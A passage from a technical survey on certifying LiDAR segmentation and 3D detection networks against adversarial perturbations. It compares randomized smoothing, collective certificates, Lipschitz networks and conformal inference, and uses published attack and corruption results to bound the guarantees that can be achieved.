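The radius comes from the usual smoothing formula, with the threshold τ in place of the measured probability. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.58 for τ = 0.99. The certified labels share this radius, so they all hold simultaneously for every perturbation within it.

The theorem in the paper slightly overstates this guarantee. According to the theorem, the model returns the same label after any perturbation of length up to R, but the proof shows only that this label keeps a probability of at least one half. If the probability falls between one half and τ, the model abstains. For example, with τ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.17, but a perturbation of length 0.04 could push a label with a probability of 0.80 below the threshold. An attacker whose perturbation stays within the radius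 can't turn a "pedestrian" point into a "road" point but may be able to make the model abstain.

There are two simple fixes. The vehicle could use the majority label without a threshold and apply τ only when it issues certificates. Or it could keep the threshold of 0.75 and issue a certificate only when the label's probability is above 0.91, which is enough to keep that probability above 0.75 throughout the radius.

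As with classifiers, the certificate also covers reordering the points if the network treats them as an unordered set. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* shows that adding Gaussian noise and taking a separate vote for each point preserve this property.

### Results on 2,048 points

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 ShapeNet objects, each with 2,048 points and scaled to a radius of 1. The base network was a PointNet++, a successor to PointNet that also uses local neighbourhoods, trained with noise of σ = 0.25. Without smoothing, it labelled 81% of points correctly, compared with 90% for a network trained without noise. The table gives the results for smoothing with the same noise level and an overall error probability of 0.001.

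| Threshold τ | Copies in the second batch | Certified radius | Correct and certified | Abstained | Certified but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 62% | 32% | about 6% |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 52% | 44% | about 4% |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 41% | 56% | about 3% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 20% | 78% | about 2% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. It gives the share of points whose label is stable but wrong, which the vehicle can't distinguish from the correct ones.

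If the movement is spread evenly over 2,048 points, a radius of 0.17 allows each point to move by 0.0037. For a 4.5 m car scaled to this size, that is about 9 mm, and the largest radius in the table allows about 3 cm. The guarantee for a single object therefore covers movements comparable to sensor noise.

More noise with a lower threshold works better for large radii. With σ = 0.5 in both training and smoothing, and τ = 0.95, SegCertify certified 30% of points at a radius of 0.82, compared to 20% at a radius of 0.58 with the weaker noise.

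A second set of networks also received the surface normal at each point, the direction perpendicular to the surface. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy rose to 78% for τ = 0.75 and 39% for τ = 0.99. But the noise changed only the positions, so these certificates hold only if the normals stay exact. A LiDAR system has to estimate normals from the positions of neighbouring points, so moving those points would change the normals too. The lower figures, from the networks without normals, are therefore the better guide for LiDAR.

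Certified accuracy was much closer to ordinary accuracy for images. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs, the base network labelled 91% of pixels correctly, and SegCertify certified 88% at a radius of 0.17. Fischer and colleagues explain that noise can move a 3D point onto a different part of the object, while it changes a pixel's colour but not its position. With σ = 0.25, a typical point moves by about 0.43, or a fifth of the length of the longest object. A point from a chair leg may land beside the seat, where the network may reasonably label it as part of the seat.

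Street scans have many such boundaries, for example between kerb and road or wheel and ground. Noise of 25 cm would also blur pedestrians, so the model would probably abstain on many of their points. A planner could treat unlabelled points as obstacles, but if a third of the road had no label, the car could hardly drive.

Fischer and colleagues also smoothed over random 3D rotations, using a network that takes surface normals as input. They report 61% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.17 radians (about 10°), measured jointly over three rotation angles. This guarantee is doubtful because the formula for the radius assumes that the angles of successive rotations add. Chu and colleagues point out that this is true for rotations about one fixed axis but not for general 3D rotations.

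### From one object to a whole scan

A LiDAR scan has about 50 times as many points as these objects, so it needs a stricter correction. This is less of a problem than it may seem. If all n copies in the second batch agree on a point's label, the p-value is τⁿ, and the Bonferroni correction accepts the label if

τⁿ ≤ α/N, or n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

The number of copies therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. The table gives the smallest n for α = 0.001.

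| Labels tested together | τ = 0.75 | τ = 0.95 | τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 135 | 688 |
| 2,048 (a ShapeNet object) | 51 | 284 | 1,446 |
| 100,000 (a LiDAR scan) | 65 | 360 | 1,833 |
| 2.1 million (a Cityscapes image) | 75 | 419 | 2,136 |

The Cityscapes experiments already handled about 20 times as many labels as a LiDAR scan has. Their results also agree with the formula, which predicts that with 300 copies no pixel can receive a certificate above τ = 0.93. Fischer and colleagues saw certified accuracy fall gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapse.

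Points without unanimous labels need more copies. If a label's true probability is 0.80 and τ is 0.75, a single point considered alone needs about 680 copies for an even chance of a certificate. A point in a full scan of 100,000 points needs about 2,250, or about three times as many.

Fischer and colleagues also describe a weaker correction that allows a fixed number of false certificates. Allowing up to 100 in a full scan would reduce the minimum number of copies at τ = 0.75 from 65 to 48. This is a poor choice for a vehicle, because the 100 false certificates could include every return from a pedestrian.

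The L2 budget is a much bigger obstacle because all the points share it. Covering a 1 cm movement of every point takes a radius of 3.16 m. Even at τ = 0.99, that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.36 m on every coordinate, which would destroy the shape of every pedestrian and most cars.

Running time is another obstacle. A sensor that turns ten times a second leaves 100 milliseconds per scan. Even with the minimum of 65 copies, each pass of the network would have to finish in about 1.5 milliseconds, not counting the first batch. On a graphics card from 2018, SegCertify took 54 seconds per ShapeNet object with 1,000 copies and 497 seconds with 10,000. Some of the computation is avoidable. On the street photographs, the p-values alone took about 30 seconds per image, but 100 copies give only 101 possible counts, so a short table of precomputed p-values could replace nearly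 all of that work.

### Whole scenes

Nobody appears to have published a segmentation certificate for SemanticKITTI, nuScenes or an indoor scene. Robustness studies of street scans instead measure performance under specific disturbances. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) tests networks on corrupted scans, and *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) attacks both segmentation networks and detectors.

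Recent work that builds on SegCertify concerns images. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies which pixels matter to a classifier's decision, and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) compares SegCertify with another probabilistic guarantee on Cityscapes.

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 images in a dataset that are most similar to each input image, and add noise mainly in the directions in which those images differ. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that is long in those directions. On pictures of faces, with σ = 0.5 and τ = 0.75, SegCertify certified 84.3% of pixels with this noise and 26.9% with ordinary noise. The two figures cover different sets of perturbations, because σ multiplies the measured variation among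 similar images for the first figure and the raw pixel scale for the second.

The certificate also holds only for a fixed noise shape, so the guarantee would no longer apply if a system searched for similar images again after an attack and obtained a different shape. Adapting the method to LiDAR would require a way to match points between scans, since two scans of similar streets have different numbers of points in different places. A simpler option would be to add noise only along each laser beam, where distance errors occur. This would keep points from drifting sideways onto neighbouring objects, but all the distance errors would still share one L2 budget.

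In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) avoid the need for noisy copies by training networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the outputs can change for a given change in the input. If a pixel's label outscores the runner-up by a large enough margin, no input change within the certified radius can alter the label. At a radius of 0.17 on Cityscapes, their method certified 77.3% of pixels in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify certified 84.8% with a different network but took about 63 seconds.

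The Lipschitz guarantee is deterministic and applies to the network that the vehicle would run. The approach could probably work for a PointNet, whose layers are all continuous. Networks that sort points into voxels have no such bound because their output can jump when a point crosses a voxel boundary. The radius would still be a single L2 budget for the whole scan.

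## Bounding how many point labels one perturbation can change

A budget for the whole scan also restricts the attacker, who has to divide it among all the labels. SegCertify certifies each label separately and then counts the certificates, so it doesn't account for this restriction. Neither do recent methods built on it, such as the one by Niazi and colleagues. The count is valid but can be far too low, because it allows a different perturbed scan for every label when the network only receives one.

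Suppose a scan contains ten objects, and the labels on each object depend only on that object's own points. For each object, a certificate proves that the labels survive up to four changed points, but five might flip them all. If an attacker can change any ten points in the scan, any one object could receive five of the changes, so separate certificates can't guarantee the labels on any object. But at most two objects can receive five changes each. A collective certificate, which bounds how many outputs a single perturbation can change, therefore guarantees that at least eight objects keep their labels.

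### The attacker's best plan

In *Collective Robustness Certificates*, Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) turn this argument into an optimization problem. They first presented the method for graphs in 2021, but it applies to any model that gives many labels to one input. For each label n, the method requires the receptive field (the part of the input that can influence the label) and pₙ, the smallest number of changes at which the label's own certificate fails.

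Let r be the attacker's total budget and bₘ the number of changes to element m of the input (0 or 1 if the elements are points). Let tₙ be 1 if label n might change and 0 if it is safe. The attacker's best plan is then to

maximize Σ tₙ

subject to Σ bₘ over the receptive field of n ≥ pₙ·tₙ for every label n, and Σ bₘ over the whole input ≤ r.

Under the first constraint, a label can change only if there are enough input changes within its receptive field. The number of labels that change cannot exceed the maximum, whichever perturbation the attacker chooses.

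Finding the exact maximum takes too long for large inputs, so Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractional values of bₘ and tₙ, which turns the problem into a linear program. This gives the attacker options that don't exist in reality, so the relaxed answer can overstate the damage but never understate it, and the certificate stays sound. If each of the ten objects has 100 labels and the budget is 12 points, the exact answer is 200 lost labels. The relaxed answer is 240, because the attacker can use the last two points on 40% of a third object.

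The experiments used citation networks, in which each node is a paper and the model predicts its subject. On Citeseer, which has 2,110 papers, the certificate covered an average of 351.73 deleted attributes, up from 7.18. The model had two layers, so each label depended only on papers at most two links away, and Citeseer has fewer than two links per paper. Few systems have labels that each depend on so small a part of the input. Computing one certificate took 0.29 seconds on Citeseer and 336 seconds on PubMed, which has 19,717 papers and therefore about a fifth as many labels as a LiDAR scan.

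Without locality, the method gains nothing. If every label depends on the whole input, the same ten changes count against all of them.

### Localized smoothing

In many networks, every output depends on the whole input but mostly on what is nearby. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger et al., 2022) presents a method for such networks. It divides an image into grid cells and smooths the labels of each cell with a separate noise distribution, which adds little noise to the cell itself and more to cells farther away. The strong noise makes the labels insensitive to distant changes, and keeping the noise weak near the cell preserves accuracy.

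If the noise has standard deviation σ_d in coordinate d, and a label has probability q under that noise, the label survives every perturbation δ for which

Σ δ_d²/σ_d² < (Φ⁻¹(q))².

A distant change uses up less of the label's tolerance because σ_d is larger there. A linear program then finds how to divide the attacker's budget among the cells to break the most certificates.

Suppose an image has two cells, the noise is 0.1 in a label's own cell and 1 in the other, and q = 0.99 for every label. A perturbation of length 0.23 inside one cell is enough to break the certificates for that cell's labels, so if each certificate is evaluated separately, neither cell's labels count as robust at that length. A single perturbation needs a length of 0.33 to break the certificates in both cells, and with 24 cells it needs a length of 1.03 to break them in all 24.

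On 100 photographs from the Pascal-VOC dataset, localized smoothing improved on SegCertify, but its 15 noise distributions required 15 times as many noisy images. The segmentation network was a U-Net, and the grid had 15 cells. In one pair of settings, SegCertify had a mean IoU of 46.3% and an average certified radius of 0.24, while localized smoothing had a mean IoU 6.1 points higher and a radius of 0.25. (For segmentation, IoU compares the pixels that the network assigns to a class with the pixels that truly belong to it.) In another setting, the linear program extended the largest certified radius from 0.45 to 1.15. But when SegCertify received the same total number of noisy images as localized smoothing, it was better over most of the range.

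The results for street photographs were worse. On Cityscapes, with 24 cells and a DeepLabv3 network, localized smoothing gave stronger certificates than SegCertify only for models with a mean IoU below 21%, even though it used 24 times as many noisy images. When both methods used the same number of images, the threshold was 11%, an accuracy too low for driving.

Schuchardt and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. They hadn't trained these networks on the localized noise, distance between grid cells may not reflect what the network relies on, and DeepLabv3 uses dilated convolutions, which skip pixels to cover a wider area. They conclude that some models, particularly in image segmentation, don't fit the assumption that nearby inputs matter most.

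The method worked better on graphs. On Citeseer, some locally smoothed models were over seven percentage points more accurate than any ordinarily smoothed one, and average certified radii for deleted attributes were up to three times as large. LiDAR networks could resemble either case, depending on how they pass information between points.

### How far a change travels in a LiDAR network

Nobody seems to have published a collective certificate for a LiDAR network, so the receptive fields below come from the way the layers work.

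In a network built from convolutions on a grid, the receptive field has a fixed maximum size, but it can be large. In the PointPillars backbone, a pillar can influence features nearly 12 m away in each direction, so the detector's 70.4 by 80 m grid has room for only about 12 outputs with separate receptive fields. Segmentation networks often reduce the resolution several times and then restore it. With 5 cm voxels and four halvings, the coarsest cells are 80 cm wide, and each 3 × 3 × 3 convolution at that level extends the field by 80 cm in each direction.

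Sparse convolutions pass information only through occupied cells, so an attacker who adds points can connect two areas that were separate. The certificate must therefore account for every receptive field the attacker could create, not just the field in the original scan. In a graph where the attacker can add any link, this makes every field as large as the graph, which Schuchardt and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. But in a voxel grid, the field never exceeds that of a dense convolution with the same layers, however many cells the attacker fills. A cap on the number of voxels, as in SECOND, would still make distant parts of the scan depend on each other.

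Networks that work directly on points often collect each point's k nearest neighbours, which can change when points move. If an attacker can delete or move at most r points, any new neighbour that was in the original scan and didn't move must have been among the point's k + r nearest in that scan. For 16 neighbours and ten changes, that means the nearest 26. This is manageable for one layer, but the number of points that can affect a label multiplies with depth. Some networks have no useful limit on how many labels one change can affect. PointNet++, for example, usually picks the centres of its neighbourhoods one after another, each as far as possible from those already chosen, so moving a single point can change the centres across the whole scan.

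Other segmentation networks convert the scan to a range image, with one row per laser beam, one column per direction and the measured distance as the pixel value. The receptive field is then a wedge that widens with distance. In an image with 2,048 columns, a receptive field that extends 64 columns to each side is 4 m wide at 10 m from the sensor and 20 m wide at 50 m. An attacker who changes only the distances measured along the beams can't enlarge it, because every return stays in its own pixel. But neighbouring pixels can show points many metres apart, for instance where the outline of a pedestrian at 10 m meets a wall at 30 m. Localized smoothing would treat the wall as close to the pedestrian and add little noise to it.

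With global pooling or attention across the whole scan, every label can in principle depend on every return. The segmentation version of PointNet has this property because it uses globally pooled features. Restricting attention to fixed windows would restore a limit, as would cutting the scan into tiles and running the network on each one separately. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues tested tiling on photographs, using a 2 × 2 grid, and it increased the certified radii with no loss of accuracy compared with SegCertify. In a street scene, however, tile boundaries would cut through cars.

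### What a certificate for a scan would need

A collective certificate helps only if the attacker has a single budget for the whole scene. A limit of ten added returns, or a limit on the perturbation's total L2 length, makes the attacker choose between distant objects. If the perturbation set instead lets every point move by 1 cm, the attacker can do the worst possible damage everywhere at once.

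Locality helps in that case too, because only movements within a label's receptive field can affect that label. If the field contains 1,000 of the scan's 100,000 points, the L2 radius needed to cover a 1 cm movement of every point falls from 3.16 m to 32 cm, and the noise needed at τ = 0.99 falls from 1.36 m to 14 cm. A strictly local network would remove much of the problem that makes SegCertify impractical for whole scans. The reduction is smaller for wider fields, and a field containing a tenth of the scan still needs 43 cm of noise.

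For added, deleted and moved points, the first requirement is a certificate for each label that gives the number of changes the label can tolerate. The voting methods for single objects are poor candidates because they would tolerate only about three changes for a pedestrian with 30 returns. The budget should also not depend on the order of the points. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* uses a matched distance that has this property. The certificate can cover only points present in both scans, since deleted points no longer have labels and added points had none to preserve.

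The certificate should also count objects instead of labels. A guarantee that at most 500 of 100,000 labels change sounds strong, but 16 pedestrians with 30 returns each have only 480 labels between them. The optimization problem could handle this with one more variable per object. Let u be 1 if the object is lost, and require that

Σ tₙ over the object's labels ≥ u · (half the number of its labels).

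The attacker then maximizes the number of lost objects. Even this bound doesn't identify which objects survive. A guarantee that at most two of ten pedestrians disappear is of little use if one of them could be directly ahead of the vehicle, so objects in its path need their own certificates.

The size of the linear program shouldn't be a serious obstacle. The Cityscapes experiments grouped inputs and outputs into 24 cells and rounded the certificates in each cell to 2,048 levels, which left about 49,000 variables. The linear program took 2.8 seconds, while producing the noisy samples for one image took 1,204 seconds.

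A collective bound can come from voting as well as from receptive fields. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) splits training data among many models that vote, and bounds how many predictions an attacker can change by corrupting that data under one total budget. PointCert also uses voting, across groups of points, so a similar calculation might work there if a model could label a scan reliably from groups that each contain a small share of it.

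### Lipschitz networks

The segmentation networks of Massena and colleagues get a collective bound from the size of the change in their outputs, without any information about receptive fields. Let M be the margin by which a pixel's label outscores the runner-up. To flip the label, an attacker has to change that pixel's scores by a Euclidean length of at least M/√2, for example by lowering the top score by M/2 and raising the runner-up by the same amount. If the network has Lipschitz constant L, an input change of length ε can change all the scores together by at most Lε. A pixel taken alone is therefore safe within the radius

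R = M/(√2·L).

Since each pixel has its own scores, the squared changes add up across pixels. An attacker can change the labels of a set of pixels only if the sum of their squared radii R² is at most ε². To bound the number of changed labels, the method adds up R² starting with the smallest and counts how many pixels fit within ε². Suppose 100 pixels each have a radius of 0.05 and ε is 0.17. If each pixel is certified separately, all 100 labels could change, but the collective bound shows that at most 11 can change at once.

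The calculation adds almost nothing to the running time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes certificates for such networks as requiring a single pass. Massena and colleagues took about 0.1 seconds to certify each image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is ten times as many pixels as a LiDAR scan has points. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) defines real-time operation as finishing one scan before the next arrives. A Lipschitz network could plausibly meet this standard for the SemanticKITTI sensor, but the nuScenes sensor turns twice as fast and allows only 50 milliseconds per scan.

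The Lipschitz network trained only for accuracy had a mean IoU of 51.8%, compared with 64.6% for the same design without the Lipschitz constraint. Its margins were also too small for useful certificates. Training for larger margins fixed this but lowered accuracy further.

The averages also hide what happens to small classes. At a radius of 0.1, the network had certified correct labels for 81.8% of all pixels, but the guarantee for people had almost vanished:

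| Radius | Guaranteed IoU for the "person" class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4% |
| 0.01 | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |

People occupy few pixels, so the attacker can use the whole budget on them. Part of the decline probably comes from slack in the bound, which allows any change in the scores up to the limit, including changes that no input could cause. In tests on pet photographs, attacks did less damage than the bound allowed, and the gap widened at larger radii.

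Network size seems to be less of an obstacle than it was. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled Lipschitz image classifiers to between one and two billion parameters and achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier work. A more specific obstacle for point clouds is that standard attention layers have no Lipschitz bound. Massena and colleagues excluded attention for this reason, and the same restriction would rule out most point cloud transformers.

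PointNet's max pooling has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the segmentation version then copies the pooled feature to all N points. A change in that feature appears N times in the output, so the constant for all the labels together can reach √(N + 1). That is about 45 for 2,048 points and about 316 for a full scan of about 100,000 points, and a collective bound would shrink by the same factor. Scaling down the pooled feature could compensate, but the feature would then have almost no influence on the labels. Separate certificates for each point avoid this problem because the constant for a single point's output is only √2, but they lose the advantage of a collective bound.

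A network with soft voxels and only local layers looks more promising, although smaller cells make it more sensitive. If a weight falls from 1 to 0 over the width of a cell, it changes by 6.25 per metre for 16 cm pillars and 20 per metre for 5 cm voxels. Massena and colleagues suggest using receptive fields to tighten their bound, and a LiDAR version of the bound would need this because all the points share one L2 budget.

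### Conformal inference

The method in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* certifies far more pixels, but only against random perturbations. Like the sampling step in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, it estimates a range for every output of the unmodified network, then enlarges all the ranges by a single factor computed from a separate calibration set. Conformal inference, which makes no assumption about the shape of the output distribution, then provides a guarantee for new random perturbations. A pixel counts as robust if its label scores highest throughout these ranges.

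With 921 calibration samples, the certified pixels all keep their labels at the same time in at least 99% of random perturbations, with 99.7% confidence. This guarantee comes from sampling, so it doesn't cover the worst case. A more elaborate version fits a convex shape around the sampled outputs and needs ranges only for the remaining error. It did about as well as the simple version on Cityscapes, so the comparison with smoothing uses the simple one. The network had 66 million parameters, and each image took 210 seconds.

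| Radius | Uncertified pixels: SegCertify | Uncertified pixels: adaptive version of SegCertify | Uncertified pixels: conformal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.064% |
| 0.41 | 12% | 9% | 0.073% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.076% |

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) introduces the adaptive version, which makes the model abstain on fewer pixels.

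The last column hardly changes as the radius grows almost fivefold, but this is due more to the random perturbations than to the network. The input has 6.3 million numbers, so a random perturbation of length 0.82 typically changes each of them by 0.0003, or about a twelfth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Such noise would have little effect on almost any network, but an attacker could concentrate the same length on a few pixels. SegCertify's figures account for such an attacker, but only for the smoothed model, so the columns measure different things.

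The paper acknowledges that its guarantee depends on the assumed uniform distribution and proposes a more robust form of conformal inference as future work. That could protect against a somewhat different noise distribution, but probably not against an attacker who always uses the same harmful perturbation. The stronger deterministic guarantee wasn't available for the study's other three networks, which had 5 to 15 million parameters, because the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NNV both ran out of memory on all of them.

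Conformal inference would be the easiest of these methods to apply to LiDAR because it treats the network as a black box, so voxel jumps, attention and neighbour searches don't matter. A scan with 100,000 points and 19 classes has 1.9 million scores, fewer than the 2.5 million in the Cityscapes test. At 50 milliseconds per pass, 921 samples would take 46 seconds, which is acceptable for testing before deployment but not on the road. The engineer would also have to replace the uniform distribution with a realistic model of sensor errors, including errors that affect many returns at once. If returns can disappear, the number of scores changes, so the engineer would need to choose a fixed set of points or locations at which to compare labels.

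## What attack and corruption tests say about achievable guarantees

Few certificates exist for LiDAR networks, but researchers have often attacked them, and each successful attack limits what can be certified. If even one scan in a perturbation set makes the network fail, no proof method can certify the network on that set. Certified accuracy therefore cannot exceed accuracy under attack for any set that contains the attacked scans.

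A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, so the true worst case can lie anywhere between the certified figure and the lowest figure under attack. For SECOND in COMMIT's 25° turning scenes, that range ran from 0% certified to 96.8% under attack. The lowest figure under attack caps the achievable guarantee only for the trained network tested, so retraining can raise the cap.

Most detection studies report mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects or adds false boxes. The mAP under attack caps the certified mAP. It doesn't strictly cap the share of objects with a presence certificate, since a detector could find every object and still have a lower mAP because of false boxes.

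### Moving every point by a few centimetres

Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked eight detectors on the KITTI driving data, limiting how far each point could move. With a limit of 10 cm, the mAP of PointPillars fell from 67.2% to 4.9%. With a limit of 5 cm, it fell to about a third of its original value, or about 22%, so no method could certify a higher mAP for that network and perturbation set.

Perturbations computed for one detector were also tested on the others. The table gives the share of its original mAP that each detector kept at 10 cm.

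| Detector | Attack computed for the detector itself | Most harmful attack computed for another detector | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7% | 80% | 7% |
| PointRCNN | 14% | 57% | 14% |
| 3DSSD | 19% | 56% | 19% |
| PV-RCNN | 48% | 51% | 48% |
| SECOND | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| Part-A² | 75% | 53% | 53% |
| Voxel-RCNN | 80% | 58% | 58% |
| PDV | 62% | 60% | 60% |

The last four detectors are voxel-based, and perturbations computed for PointRCNN harmed all four more than perturbations computed for the detectors themselves. Because the gradient does not account for voxel changes, one attack computed for SECOND, with movements of up to 7 cm, raised its mAP to 103% of the original value. Reversing the direction of movement lowered it to 86%. Someone who ran only the first attack might have concluded that SECOND could withstand movements of 7 cm.

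A certificate that preserves 90% of the original mAP must be limited to less than 5 cm for PointPillars and less than 7 cm for SECOND. A 1 cm certificate is still possible for SECOND.

A simpler encoder raises the cap on achievable guarantees for PointPillars. Without each point's offsets from the pillar's centre and from the mean of the pillar's points, the network kept 84% of its mAP at 5 cm and 64% at 10 cm. Removing these offsets would also make the encoder easier to verify.

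### Newer detectors

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* compares two older detectors, PointPillars and CenterPoint, with two recent ones, PillarNeSt and FocalFormer3D. Three of its five attacks move, add or delete points to lower the detector's confidence. The table shows what share of its original average precision each detector lost on nuScenes. The first figure is for cars and the second is for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

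| Detector | Grid | Moved points | Added points | Deleted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | pillars | 10% / 24% | 85% / 37% | 26% / 18% |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20% / 39% | 32% / 55% | 25% / 41% |
| CenterPoint | voxels | 66% / 86% | 4% / 22% | 15% / 32% |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 39% / 82% | 8% / 32% | 21% / 35% |

The paper concludes that pillar detectors withstand moved points better than voxel detectors. But PointPillars, which lost the least here, was the most fragile of the eight detectors that Zhang, Hou and Yuan attacked. The two studies used different data and attacks. The small loss on nuScenes may only mean that this attack works poorly against PointPillars, since the paper describes it as particularly effective against voxel-based models.

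Its conclusion about black-box attacks, which use only the detector's output, has the same weakness. The paper infers strong robustness because one such attack reduced the detectors' average precision by less than 2.6% in most cases. The same detectors lost up to 91% when the attacker could use their gradients, and a certificate has to cover that attacker too.

The study lists these losses by type of attack, not by distance moved, so they don't give a cap on the guarantee in centimetres. Averaged over the four detectors, the attack that moves points succeeded on 70% of the originally detected objects, either changing the class or pushing the score below 0.15. At that score threshold, at most 30% of those objects could have a certificate for the right class against a set that includes these perturbations.

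### Perturbations that ignore the network

Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025), in *Hi-ALPS*, tested six detectors on KITTI with perturbations that use no information about the network's weights. They changed a quarter or half of the points on each detected object, at five levels:

1. Random points move in random directions, by at most 1% of the box's diagonal (about 5 cm for a car and 2 cm for a pedestrian).
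2. Random points move towards the centre of the box.
3. The outermost points move towards the centre.
4. Points appear or disappear at random places in the box.
5. Points appear or disappear at its outer edge.

With half of the points changed, all six detectors withstood only level 1, so the scale doesn't distinguish between them. They kept about 75% of their original mAP at level 2 and less than half at level 5. With a quarter of the points changed, some detectors did better at level 5 than at level 4, so the levels are not strictly ordered by difficulty.

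Robustness to random point movement is weak evidence of robustness in the worst case. PointPillars passed Level 1 of *Hi-ALPS* with car points moving randomly by up to 5 cm, but lost two thirds of its mAP when an attacker chose the movements within the same distance. Part of the difference is that the attacker could move every point in the scan, not just those on cars. PointRCNN was among the best detectors at the higher levels of *Hi-ALPS* and among the worst under the gradient attack, so a ranking from one kind of test may not hold for another.

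### Limits for near and far objects

The centimetre results pool objects at all distances, so separate limits for near and far objects can only be rough. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis* groups objects by distance: within 20 m, 20 to 35 m and 35 to 50 m. Nearer objects were harder to attack in most cases, but attacks that move points worked about equally well at every distance. A near car has more returns, but this also gives the attacker more points to move. The limit of a few centimetres therefore probably applies to both near and far objects.

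Limits on deleted points depend much more on distance. When Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari deleted the outermost half of each object's points, mAP fell by more than half. If the same fraction applies at every distance, the number of deletions a useful certificate could cover falls with the square of the distance, because the number of returns does.

An attacker who controls a range of directions has a similar advantage at long range. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) divided the scan into wedges 1° wide and removed the returns in selected wedges or shifted them along the laser beams. For cars 5 to 8 m ahead, changing the 30 most influential wedges reduced PointPillars' recall to zero. Seen from behind, a car at 40 m spans only 2.6°, so three or four wedges contain all its returns.

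The table applies these limits to a car seen from behind, assuming 1,200 returns at 10 m and 75 at 40 m.

| Change that the certificate covers | Upper limit at 10 m | Upper limit at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| every point moves | about 5 to 7 cm | about 5 to 7 cm |
| any of the car's returns disappear | about 600 returns | about 37 returns |
| all returns in one wedge disappear | 10° | 2.6° |

The first row uses the 90% requirement for PointPillars and SECOND. The second row gives the point where less than half of the original mAP remains, and the third gives the point where the car has no returns left. Only the third limit applies to every possible LiDAR detector, because no network can recover an object from returns that don't exist. For a pedestrian with 30 returns, the second limit would be 15.

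### Missed, mislabelled or misplaced

The attacks in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis* mostly made detectors miss objects, and false boxes were a smaller problem. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes the same failure when an attacker deletes a few influential points. A missed object violates four of the five box properties, because presence, overlap, containment and distance all require a reported box, while the fifth, the absence of false boxes, can still hold.

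For objects that the four detectors still found, heading estimates degraded more than position or size estimates. An overlap certificate may allow a moderate heading error, but a planner that uses the heading to predict a car's path could still make a bad decision.

The share of wrong classes is less clear because that study's success rate combines them with low scores. *Hi-ALPS* combines missed and misplaced objects. It counts a car as lost if the new box has an IoU below 0.7 with the old one, so a box that slides 80 cm along the car's length counts as both a lost car and a false detection. A useful test for emergency braking would separately measure how often no box of any class remains in the vehicle's path.

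### Corruption scores for segmentation

For segmentation, recent evidence comes mainly from corruption tests, which simulate weather and sensor faults but don't search for the worst case. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* trains networks on clean scans and tests them under eight corruptions: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk from other sensors, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor.

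A model's mean IoU under one corruption caps the mean IoU that can be certified for any perturbation set containing those corrupted scans. On SemanticKITTI, the sparse convolutional network MinkowskiNet had a mean IoU of 64.3% on clean scans, 58.3% with crosstalk and 32.9% with motion blur, and averaged 51.4% over all eight corruptions. That average is a valid but loose cap for a certificate that covers all eight, because motion blur alone lowers the cap to 32.9%. It is not a valid cap for a certificate that covers only crosstalk, since the model scored 58.3% there.

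The benchmark's main score, mean corruption error, is even less suitable as an upper limit on achievable guarantees. It is the network's total error on each corruption divided by MinkowskiNet's, averaged over the eight corruptions. MinkowskiNet therefore scores 100%, and a different baseline would change every network's score. KPConv and FRNet both score 99.5% on SemanticKITTI, but under motion blur KPConv's mean IoU is 25.7% and FRNet's is 54.9%.

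Even a corruption test with a stated noise size can provide little evidence about small movements. The lightest jitter in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm to each coordinate of 20% of the points. In a scan of 100,000 points, that changes 60,000 coordinates, and the largest change is typically about 21 cm. A poor result would therefore limit certificates for movements of up to about 21 cm per coordinate, but not certificates for movements of up to 5 cm.

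Accuracy on clean scans also caps the accuracy that can be certified, and this cap depends on the choice of labels. Merging the 19 SemanticKITTI classes into seven groups, such as vehicles, driveable ground and living beings, raised MinkowskiNet's mean IoU from 64.3% to 87.3%. Confusing a car with a truck, for example, no longer counted as an error. A certificate for the merged labels could therefore guarantee a higher mean IoU and still cover most distinctions that matter for braking.

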